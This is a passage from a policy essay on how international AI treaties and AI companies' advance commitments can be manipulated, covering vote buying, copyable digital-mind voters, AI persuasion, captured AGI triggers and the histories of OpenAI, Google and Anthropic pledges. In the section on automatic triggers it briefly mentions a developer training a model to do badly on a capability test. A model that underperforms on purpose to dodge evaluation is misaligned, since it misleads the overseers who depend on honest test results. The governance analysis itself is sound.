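A better test is whether aid changes when a country changes sides. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, found that Japanese aid rose by about $9 per person in the year after a country joined the pro-whaling side, rose by another $9 the following year, and then stayed there. Aid from the US, Britain and France fell by a similar amount, but it had begun to fall before the country joined, so some governments may have turned to Japan because they had lost aid elsewhere.

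Opponents of whaling could apparently buy votes too. *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Observer, describes a sting in which reporters from *The Sunday Times* posed as agents of a Swiss billionaire who wanted to protect whales. The reporters secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating over bribes.

Secret ballots would make bribery riskier, because the buyer couldn't check how a country had voted. Japan itself proposed them at every whaling meeting from 2001 to 2006. But secret ballots would also stop citizens from checking how their own government had voted, and a buyer could get around them by promising to pay every member if the vote went the buyer's way.

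Recruiting new members for their votes is easier to prevent. Existing members can vote on whether to admit new ones, or a treaty can weight votes by something that is expensive to acquire. Intelsat, for example, weighted votes by use of its satellites. Both defences favour the founders. An AI body that let members vote on admission would keep out governments paid to join, but it could just as easily keep out countries with a strong claim to a say.

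### Voters who can be copied

If digital minds had votes, someone could create new voters by copying a file. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that this would undermine one person, one vote, because digital minds could multiply far faster than humans. If a single mind were copied and the total doubled every day, there would be about 8.6 billion minds after 33 days, more than the number of people alive.

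Copies of a digital mind would probably vote alike, at least at first, since they would begin with the same memories and values. The number of votes for a policy would then depend mainly on how much computing power its supporters had. The same problem could arise in a treaty body where only governments vote. If the body weighted votes by population and counted digital minds, each government would have a reason to run as many of them as it could.

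One defence is to give all digital minds together a fixed share of the votes. They could then multiply without gaining power over humans, but they would still compete with each other for that share, so someone would have to limit the votes of each group of copies as well. That limit would have a serious drawback if the minds were conscious, because a billion distinct individuals might have the same say as one just because they started out as copies.

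Governments could instead limit copying. That would preserve equal votes, but it would mean policing data centres everywhere and restricting reproduction by beings that might be conscious. A third option is to make new copies wait before they can vote, as children do, which would delay a sudden takeover but not prevent it.

### AI that persuades

Someone who can change existing voters' minds does not need to create new voters. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

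These results don't show that AI could persuade a delegation to change its vote. Persuading someone to make a donation is very different from persuading a diplomat, who has instructions from home, colleagues who will ask questions, and often weeks to reconsider. A diplomat also expects the other side to argue, and can ask a rival AI system for a counterargument.

It may be easier to influence delegations indirectly. Governments care what their voters think, and many treaties need approval from a parliament or a referendum, so a campaign could target the public of a country with a deciding vote. Delegates might also be less wary of an AI adviser they consult every day than of an opponent's speech, especially if they have no time to read the documents the adviser summarises.

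Members could require each delegation to consult AI advisers from at least two developers and publish the advice afterwards. But if one country's AI were far ahead of the others, the second opinion would come from a weaker system, which might not reveal what the better one had left out. Banning AI advice would avoid this problem, but delegations would lose most of the help that makes it worth waiting for a convention.

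### When the losers change the rules

In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), the political scientist William Riker asked why real politics is fairly stable if, as McKelvey's results suggest, majorities can nearly always overturn any policy. A common answer is that rules keep it stable, for instance by giving committees control over what comes to a vote. Riker accepted this but argued that people also choose the rules. Those who keep losing under one set of rules will try to replace it with one that gives them better results, so the instability moves from policies to institutions.

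Riker called institutions "congealed tastes". They change more slowly than policies, partly because the effects of a new rule are harder to predict. This gives some protection against manipulation, but not if everyone can work out how each voting rule would settle the decision that matters most, because they will then argue for whichever rule gives the result they want.

After losing the International Whaling Commission's 1982 vote on banning commercial whaling, Japan recruited countries to join the commission and proposed secret ballots. It never got the three-quarters majority it needed to lift the ban, and in 2019 it left and resumed commercial whaling.

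### Capturing the trigger

Those who stand to lose from an agreement can also prevent it from taking effect. Suppose a company earning $100 billion a year must give up half its profits once an expert panel, like the one in Microsoft and OpenAI's contract, declares that AGI has arrived. Each year of delay is worth $50 billion to the company, which gives it a strong incentive to influence a few experts. It might lobby over who sits on the panel, or offer members well-paid jobs afterwards. It might also control what evidence they see, since the best evidence about a company's models usually comes from the company.

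An automatic trigger, such as a test score, would leave no experts to influence, but companies could manipulate the score instead. A developer could train a model to do badly on that particular test or withhold its best model from testing.

Another option is to use several panels. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10 percent chance of being under someone's control and refusing to make a true declaration, and a 5 percent chance of declaring too early.

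| Panels needed to declare | Chance that a true declaration fails | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring two out of three panels to agree reduces both risks compared with a single panel. The figures are correct only if the panels fail independently, which they would not if all three relied on evidence from the same company. The panels would need separate access to the models, and companies would resist that for fear of leaks. A backstop date like the one in Forethought's draft would limit the damage, although the date may be far too late or too early.

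### Amending the amendment rule

The most powerful manipulation is to change the procedure for changing the rules. In Britain, for example, the Parliament Act of 1911 allowed the House of Commons to pass most laws without the consent of the House of Lords, after a delay of about two years. In 1949 the Commons used that Act to pass another, which cut the delay to about one year. Opponents of a ban on fox hunting later argued that the Commons couldn't use the 1911 Act to enlarge the power that Act had given it. The country's highest court rejected their argument in 2005.

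Unless an amendment rule explicitly covers itself, members can get around it in two steps, first repealing the clause that protects a guarantee and then repealing the guarantee. In Forethought's draft treaty, even one step could be enough, because an ambiguity about which shares count might let the US amend the text alone.

Another safeguard is to require two votes on any amendment, some time apart. This gives weaker members time to organise and forces a majority that was bought or persuaded to hold together for longer. Many constitutions require an election between the votes. During an intelligence explosion, though, a year's delay could leave members stuck with a rule that no longer makes sense. A rule with perfect safeguards against amendment could also become as entrenched as the UN veto, which can't be removed without the consent of the states that hold it.

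### Do fixed outcomes avoid the problem?

If a treaty promises each country a third of all new resources, there is no vote to buy and no agenda to control. But people still have to write and interpret the promise, and they can manipulate both steps.

| Stage | Joint body with votes | Fixed share or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Seats, vote weights, the default outcome | Definitions, numbers, methods of measurement |
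| Taking effect | Who declares the trigger | Who declares the trigger |
| Afterwards | Every vote, the list of members, the rules | Interpretation, accounting, technical workarounds |

Companies can quickly engineer around a technical limit without having to influence officials. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it under the speed limit. Chinese companies could buy it legally until the US tightened the rules a year later. A treaty limit on AI training would face the same kind of engineering, and if changing the limit took a vote, that vote would be open to the other forms of manipulation.

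Reinterpreting a rule can be just as effective as rewriting it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned the US and the Soviet Union from developing or testing space-based missile defences. In 1985, two years after President Reagan announced a programme to build such defences, his administration left the treaty's wording unchanged but adopted a "broad" interpretation under which the ban didn't cover systems based on new technologies, such as lasers. Many senators objected that this wasn't the treaty they had approved, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the original interpretation.

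A fixed share usually limits how much a manipulator can gain. Suppose three countries are each entitled to a third of 9,000 units, and the leading country persuades a tribunal that a fifth of the resources fall outside the treaty. The other two get 2,400 units each instead of 3,000. Under majority rule, either of them could end up with nothing. This protection depends on the treaty defining resources broadly enough to cover whatever turns out to be valuable.

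Timing also favours fixed shares. Drafters who don't yet know who will lead have less reason to distort a definition than members of a joint body later have to manipulate a vote. The exception is a party with private information. For example, an AI company about to switch to a new training method might agree to a strict limit on the old one.

Disputes over interpretation come later, when everyone knows what is at stake, and they give a lot of power to whoever settles them. It may be cheaper to bribe two judges out of three than five governments out of nine. Drawing the judges by lot from a large pool just before each case would make bribery harder, though some of them might know very little about AI. The drafters can also leave the judges less to decide by using precise terms. A clause covering a third of everything the parties acquire after signing needs little interpretation, while a ban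 on research that "significantly" increases capabilities leaves almost everything to the judges.

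## What happened to AI companies' advance commitments

A company can often withdraw a promise it made on its own, which is easier than influencing an expert panel or a judge. AI companies have made advance commitments since at least 2018. Some commitments promised specific outcomes, such as a cap on profits or a ban on weapons work, and others gave a board or a trust the power to decide. Several have since come under pressure, with very different results.

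### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a nonprofit controlled the company. OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but not AGI itself. OpenAI later explained on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. This was a substantive commitment, and OpenAI controlled its trigger.

Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract like this needs a usable definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, offers only "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 the companies agreed on a financial test, as the technology news site The Information reported in 2024. Under this test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate about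 $100 billion in profits, the maximum total that its earliest investors could claim.

Even with a precise figure, someone would still have had to forecast what a system could earn. The test also protected Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't cut it off without first having technology that could earn enough to pay the early investors in full.

OpenAI (2025) announced the next version that October in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The declaration also mattered less, because Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

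The revenue share still depended on the panel. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reports the share as 20 percent of OpenAI's product sales, so both companies had good reason to care who sat on the panel.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that the two companies had replaced the arrangement.

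| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |

OpenAI's payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI did not publicly declare AGI during the six months that the panel was part of the contract.

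OpenAI probably wanted the freedom to sell through other cloud providers more than it wanted a better definition of AGI, so the vague trigger may not have been the main reason for the change. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal.

OpenAI gave up the chance that its payments to Microsoft would end early, and Microsoft gave up the chance that they would continue for decades because AGI never arrived. Each exchanged a gamble for something closer to a guaranteed amount, much as the two powers do in Moorhouse's model.

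OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite the 2019 clause because they needed only each other's agreement. The clause had also protected the public by keeping AGI under a nonprofit's control, regardless of how much Microsoft had paid. The public had no vote on either rewrite, and Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become.

### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI's other big financial promise had a similar purpose. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

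OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was a substantive commitment, but the company and its investors could renegotiate it. The Economist has reported that they arranged for the cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate it would be about six times as high after ten years and almost 1,500 times as high after forty, so it would eventually have stopped limiting returns.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the cap on investors' profits and the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, had the power to challenge it. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control but that investors would get ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI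 companies.

When OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025, the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company. Whether that stake is worth more than its old claim on profits above the cap depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose the cap would have limited investors to $100 billion in total, and the nonprofit keeps its 26 percent. The nonprofit then does better with shares if total profits stay below about $135 billion. If they reach $1 trillion, it gets $260 billion instead of $900 billion. The real caps were more complicated, but the new arrangement gives the nonprofit much less if profits are extremely large, which is the case the cap was meant for.

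### Two promises without a counterparty

The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to start helping it. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

This is a substantive commitment with a trigger that OpenAI controls completely. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is, and it can amend the Charter without outside approval. Willison found that the Charter hadn't changed since at least March 2019, and OpenAI has never announced that any rival met the condition, so it has kept the promise in place without having to give anything up. A company that thought a rival was about to win would also have strong reason to doubt that the rival was value-aligned.

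In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. The list followed protests by thousands of employees against Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also wrote that the company would adapt its approach as it learned.

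Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. In place of the list, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law and human rights. This replaced a fairly clear substantive rule with a standard that Google itself applies. No customer or regulator had a right to object, and this time employees didn't stop the change.

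### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic also restricted military use of its models, but its customer, the US Defense Department, wanted the restrictions removed. Anthropic had won a contract with the department in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

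In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to agree. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California soon blocked the measures challenged in that court, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

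Anthropic's management could have dropped the two limits at any time, and no outsider was forcing it to keep them. The limits survived the ultimatum because the people in charge were willing to accept the consequences of refusing. That reflects well on them, but it gives little assurance that their successors would do the same. The dispute also shows that a powerful outsider can use its leverage to press a company to break a promise as well as to keep one.

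### The OpenAI board's power over its chief executive

The clearest test of a procedural commitment came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. OpenAI had given the nonprofit's directors control of the company so that investors couldn't overrule them. The board had the legal power to fire him and said he had not been consistently candid with it.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days of firing Altman, the board had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left. The board gave in without a court ruling or a change to the rules, because the company it controlled would have been worth little without its staff.

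Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel. It later spun off its ice cream business.

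In Fried and Reiter's view, both sets of guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This claim is better supported for Ben & Jerry's, where the outcome was exactly what the directors had tried to prevent. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if its board had never acted, though Fried points out that Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left.

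The board formally kept its power. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety grounds. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Fried notes that Altman chose that board. He doubts the directors will do anything drastic soon, but considers them no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the arrangement if the arrangement made it harder to sell shares to the public.

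### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, describes a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors. Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority of its directors within four years.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's lawyers, describes three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, they could instead agree on one with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, since the stakes would rise and there would be less need to experiment.

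*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders couldn't judge the trust without knowing the terms on which stockholders could overrule it. Fried thinks this override makes the trust workable, because trustees who can lose their positions will back down before they provoke investors too far. Both can be right, because an override that reassures investors will also make the trust a weaker guarantee for everyone else.

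Anthropic kept its promise about the board more than a year early, but only briefly. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority in April 2026. One of the four trust appointees resigned in May, and the pseudonymous author loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty in early October. The trust still had the right to a majority, but for months its appointees were only three of the six serving directors, and the chief executive could normally break a tie.

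Anthropic went public in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had set out a structure in which the trust elects most of the directors and a single "Class F" share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the general vote. After the listing, Zinner counted four seats for the trust and three for the general vote, which the founders can win by themselves (*Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

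The founders' share may have changed who can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an earlier version of the company's charter, concluded that the trust's stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it. loops found no override in the 2026 certificate either, and inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. If the override counts general votes, outside investors can't reach even a majority without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

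Fried had expected pressure from investors to restrain the trustees. Mowshowitz thinks that pressure would now come from the founders and employees, including the executives the trust's directors are supposed to oversee.

Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has left, and the newer members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anyone who trusted the arrangement in 2023 because of its trustees was relying on a rule that let those trustees choose very different successors.

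The trust can still elect most of the board, but nobody outside knows how it would fare in a serious conflict with management. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to act through directors, who would face the same threat of mass resignations that defeated OpenAI's board.

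### Rules for revising safety frameworks

Most leading AI developers have a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards those capabilities require. The safeguards are substantive commitments, and the rules for revising the document are procedural ones.

In its first framework, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Its board could change the policy after consulting the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a much more conditional promise to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It argued that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. Mowshowitz similarly reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own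 but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025, which lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for capability limits on all companies responds to the same worry about falling behind.

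Companies can follow their revision rules and still weaken their safeguards. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish their frameworks and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It also bans materially false statements about their compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But companies may still choose weaker safeguards, and no outside body enforces most of the substance of their commitments.

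### Does the kind of commitment explain what survived?

| Commitment | Kind | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in Microsoft's licence | Substantive, with a disputed trigger | OpenAI and Microsoft together | Replaced by dates and a cap |
| Cap on OpenAI investors' returns | Substantive | OpenAI and its investors, under the attorneys general | Removed in 2025 |
| Helping a rival close to AGI | Substantive | OpenAI | Never used |
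| No weapons work at Google | Substantive | Google | Dropped in 2025 |
| Anthropic's two military limits | Substantive | Anthropic | Kept under the 2026 ultimatum |
| OpenAI board's control of the chief executive | Procedural | The board, under the attorneys general | Used once and reversed, but still exists |
| Anthropic's trust | Procedural | Trustees with others, or a supermajority without them | In place but untested |
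| Rules for revising safety frameworks | Procedural | The companies, now partly under California law | Followed while safeguards weakened |

Three of the five substantive promises are gone, while all three procedures still exist. That seems to favour procedures, though a procedure can last for years without serving its purpose. The only one tested in an open conflict failed within a week, and the framework rules lasted partly because they let companies change almost everything else.

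Outside enforcement explains some cases better. OpenAI's restructuring is the most useful comparison because the same plan put at risk both a procedural commitment, the nonprofit's control, and a substantive one, the cap on investors' profits. Only the nonprofit's control survived. The attorneys general had the power to challenge both changes, so the difference probably reflects what they were prepared to insist on.

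Enforcement explains only part of what happened. Anthropic's military limits stayed in place with no one to enforce them. Courts could have enforced the AGI clause, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft wanted them to. A court order upholding Altman's dismissal would not have brought back employees who had left.

The surviving terms each seem to have had a defender who wanted to keep them and could make them hard to change. Microsoft protected its own licence through both rewrites, the attorneys general protected the nonprofit's control, and Anthropic's leaders protected the military limits. Google's weapons pledge had no such defender by 2025. This explanation fits the commitment problem between rival states, but it was chosen after seeing the results, so it was bound to fit them fairly well.

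Eight cases are too few to settle the question. If the kind of commitment made no difference, the three that disappeared would all be substantive about 18 percent of the time. Four of the eight come from OpenAI, whose need for money probably influenced what happened to both the cap and the AGI clause, so those two aren't independent. The sample is also biased toward famous disputes, since reporters rarely cover a promise that a company keeps. And these companies haven't yet faced the situation that worried OpenAI's founders in 2018, in which one company is about to build AGI and the others have to decide whether to help it.

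## Combining fixed guarantees with open procedures

Most of the company commitments that survived had someone who wanted to keep them and had the power to do so. Governments can try to arrange this. If a treaty gives each country a fixed guarantee and a vote, the country can use its vote to defend its guarantee. Fixed guarantees and open procedures can be combined in several ways, each with a weak point.

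### A guaranteed minimum with a contest for the rest

Suppose the two powers in Moorhouse's model, which have 10,000 units to divide, promise each other 20 percent and let a contest decide who gets the remaining 60 percent. The contest could be a vote, an auction or a race to build. The winner ends up with 8,000 units and the loser with 2,000. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each side's certainty equivalent is the square root of 8,000 × 2,000, or 4,000 units. If the treaty guarantees each side a fraction f of the total, the formula is

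certainty equivalent = 10,000 × √(f(1 − f)).

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* mentions floors on losses but doesn't calculate what they would be worth, so the figures in this table extend its model. The two middle columns assume even odds. The last column assumes logarithmic utility and that the stronger side has the same chance of winning the contest as it would have of winning the race.

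| Guaranteed to each side | Value to each side, logarithmic utility | Value to each side, square-root utility | Leader accepts until its chance of winning reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the race) | 100 | 2,550 | – |
| 5% | 2,179 | 3,590 | 99% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 98% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 4,500 | 97% |
| 50% (an even split) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 92% |

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A 10 percent floor makes the deal 30 times as valuable as the race if utility is logarithmic, but only about 1.6 times as valuable if utility is the square root of resources. For a government that values every unit equally, every row is worth about 5,000 and the floor adds nothing. Under both kinds of risk aversion, however, a 20 percent floor captures about 80 percent of what the two sides would gain by replacing the race with an even split.

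An even split is still worth more than any of the floors, so the parties need a reason to leave 60 percent open. They might expect to know more later about which resources matter. With logarithmic utility, the 20 percent floor is worth as much as an even split if waiting makes everything the parties receive a quarter more valuable. With a 10 percent floor, waiting would have to make it two-thirds more valuable.

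The lower floors also stay acceptable to a leader for longer (last column), but only if the contest reflects the leader's strength. If the treaty settles the remaining 60 percent by a vote whose odds stay even, a leader will want to leave once its chance of winning the race passes 90 percent, slightly sooner than it would leave an even split.

A small guarantee is also easier to enforce. A leader that has won the contest already holds 8,000 units, so it would gain only 2,000 by breaking the treaty. With logarithmic utility, it will comply if an attempt to seize everything has about a 2 percent chance of failing, compared with 8 percent under an even split. With square-root utility, the figures are 11 and 30 percent.

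The weak point is that the model stops at the end of the contest, when one country has 8,000 units and the other has 2,000. A country with four times its rival's resources might soon be strong enough to take the rest. A floor made of chips and defences would be more secure than one made of yearly payments.

### What a vote can protect and what a right can protect

Constitutional lawyers have long faced a similar choice when they want to protect a minority. *Rights and Votes* (Levinson, 2012) compares two methods. Rights rule out certain outcomes however people vote. Votes let the minority protect itself within the decision process, and Levinson counts vetoes, reserved seats and any other power in that process as votes. Rights are therefore close to substantive commitments, and votes to procedural ones.

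Votes cover a wide range of issues but never guarantee a win, while rights guarantee a win on a short list of issues. Levinson concludes that a group with a few intense and lasting interests should usually prefer rights, and a group with many changing interests should usually prefer votes. Most countries facing advanced AI have both kinds of interest. They know they don't want to end up with nothing, which a right to a minimum share could prevent, but they can't yet tell what they will want for digital minds.

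Votes have another drawback for small groups. One ordinary vote out of nine will seldom change a result. If the drafters make that vote a veto, its holder can block any decision and demand more than a fair share. A right doesn't give its holder that power over unrelated questions.

Many constitutional designers have believed that guaranteed votes last longer than guaranteed rights. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, dismissed written rights as "parchment barriers" that a determined majority would ignore. Levinson finds it odd that nobody explained why a voting rule should do better, since it is also just a written rule that constrains the majority. Recent research has begun to offer reasons, but a small country shouldn't assume that a guaranteed seat in decision-making is safer than a guaranteed share of AI's benefits.

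Votes can also lose their value without anyone breaking a rule. When the states wrote the Constitution in 1787, Southern slaveholders relied mainly on their expected strength in Congress to protect slavery, partly because they too doubted that a written guarantee would hold. Both North and South expected the Southern population to grow faster, but the North grew faster instead, and by the late 1850s it had more than twice as many white people as the South. Slaveholders fell back on an unwritten rule that balanced the Senate by keeping the number of slave and free states equal, but when California joined as a free state, they had no new slave state to match it. Weighted votes in an AI treaty carry the same kind of risk, because their value depends on whose economy or computing power grows fastest.

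Rights and votes can replace each other, but they can also support each other. Black residents of Northern cities used their votes to win civil rights laws and get them enforced. Free speech, in turn, makes a vote more useful. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee every member access to the joint project's models and test results. Without that right, a member would have to vote on releasing a model it had never examined.

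Combining fixed guarantees with open procedures fails if one opponent is strong enough to remove both. After Reconstruction, white Southerners took away Black Southerners' votes and civil rights with about equal ease. Levinson notes that groups without formal power can sometimes keep their rights by threatening to leave or cause disruption. White South Africans, for example, gave up political control in the 1990s but could still move their money abroad. A country that makes essential chip equipment has similar leverage as long as the AI leader can't make its own.

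### Two guarantees beyond amendment

Article V of the US Constitution allows a comparison between the two kinds of guarantee. It sets out how to amend the document, which normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. It also protected two guarantees from amendment, a substantive one until a set date and a procedural one with no end date.

The substantive guarantee protected the slave trade. The Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that clause before then. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*, a committee had proposed 1800, and a South Carolina delegate got the date changed to 1808. Another South Carolinian, John Rutledge, then refused to accept an amendment procedure that would let states with no slaves change the agreement.

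In March 1807 Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day the guarantee allowed. A separate Heritage Foundation essay gives the votes as 18 to 9 in the Senate and 113 to 5 in the House, and explains that by then the domestic enslaved population was growing fast enough to supply the market. So the guarantee ended on time partly because slaveholders no longer needed the imports it had protected. Slavery itself continued for almost six more decades.

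South Carolina, which had closed its own ports to slave ships, reopened them at the end of 1803, and traders brought in roughly 40,000 captive Africans before the ban took effect. An end date limits how long a bad guarantee lasts, but it also gives people a reason to use the guarantee as much as they can before it expires.

The procedural guarantee that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent is still in force. Roger Sherman of Connecticut feared that three-quarters of the states might unite against the others, perhaps even abolishing them. Madison objected that if the convention granted one such exception, every state would demand its own. According to a companion essay, also titled *Prohibition on Amendment*, the delegates still accepted the Senate clause without debate because the small states were so unhappy.

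In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. California now has almost 70 times as many as Wyoming, and each still has two senators. The Senate clause has protected small states as Sherman hoped, but it has also preserved a 1787 bargain in a country that has changed greatly. An AI treaty that gave its founders permanent equal votes could become unrepresentative much sooner.

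Even this clause may have gaps. The Constitution Annotated's *Amending the Constitution* (2022), an official commentary, describes a scholarly debate over whether repealing the protection first would get around it, and argues that this would still violate the plain text. It is less clear whether an amendment could leave every state with two senators but move the Senate's powers elsewhere, which would make the guaranteed seats worth less.

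### Making some clauses harder to change than others

Drafters can make some provisions harder to amend than others without forbidding amendment, by setting a different threshold for each. Maryland's 1776 constitution did this. The legislature could amend it by voting for a change both before and after an election, but the Constitution Annotated notes that changes affecting the government of the Eastern Shore, a region across the Chesapeake Bay from the capital, needed a larger majority.

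A treaty on AI could set three voting thresholds for amendments. Changing a country's guaranteed minimum share might require unanimity, changing the voting weights three-quarters of members, and updating a technical limit, such as the amount of computation allowed in a training run, a simple majority. Members could then update the limits as the technology changes without putting any country's minimum share at risk.

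Requiring unanimity for everything would be a mistake. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, could be amended only if every state agreed. So Congress couldn't get the power to collect import duties, although one delegate complained that eleven or even twelve of the thirteen states had agreed to some of its proposals.

When clauses have separate amendment thresholds, a majority can weaken a strongly protected clause by changing a less protected one that it depends on. Suppose changing each country's 20 percent share of "new resources" requires unanimity, but a simple majority can decide what counts as a resource. A majority could then reduce the guarantee without changing the percentage, by excluding orbital solar power from the definition. The drafters would have to protect the definition and the thresholds themselves as strongly as the share. Madison's objection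 applies here too, because once one country gets unanimous protection for its favourite clause, the others will ask for the same, and eventually almost nothing will be easy to change.

### Five legal tools and one agreement

Contract law offers more ways to settle part of a deal now and leave the rest for later. O'Keefe describes five, which are easiest to compare by applying each to the same agreement. Suppose the Netherlands promises to supply an American-led AI project with chip-making machines for ten years, and the project promises the Dutch access to its best models.

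An option is a promise to keep an offer open. The Dutch could pay for the right to buy 2 percent of the project at a fixed price within a year of AGI, and decide once they know what the stake is worth. But they can only accept or decline that offer, so if electricity turns out to matter more than equity, the option won't get them electricity. O'Keefe suggests making options more flexible by combining them with other tools, for example by giving one side an option to reopen the whole agreement.

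Impossibility doctrines release people from a contract when events make one of its basic assumptions false. In standard American illustrations, a fire that destroys a grain elevator releases the firm repairing it, but a shipowner must still complete a voyage for the agreed price when the closure of the Suez Canal lengthens it from 10,000 miles to 13,000. If the project's AI invented a way to make chips without Dutch machines, the Americans might claim that the deal no longer made sense. Treaty law has a similar rule for a "fundamental change of circumstances", but O'Keefe cites a legal scholar who found that no country had ever won a court case by invoking it. The two governments would do better to specify in the deal which events release them.

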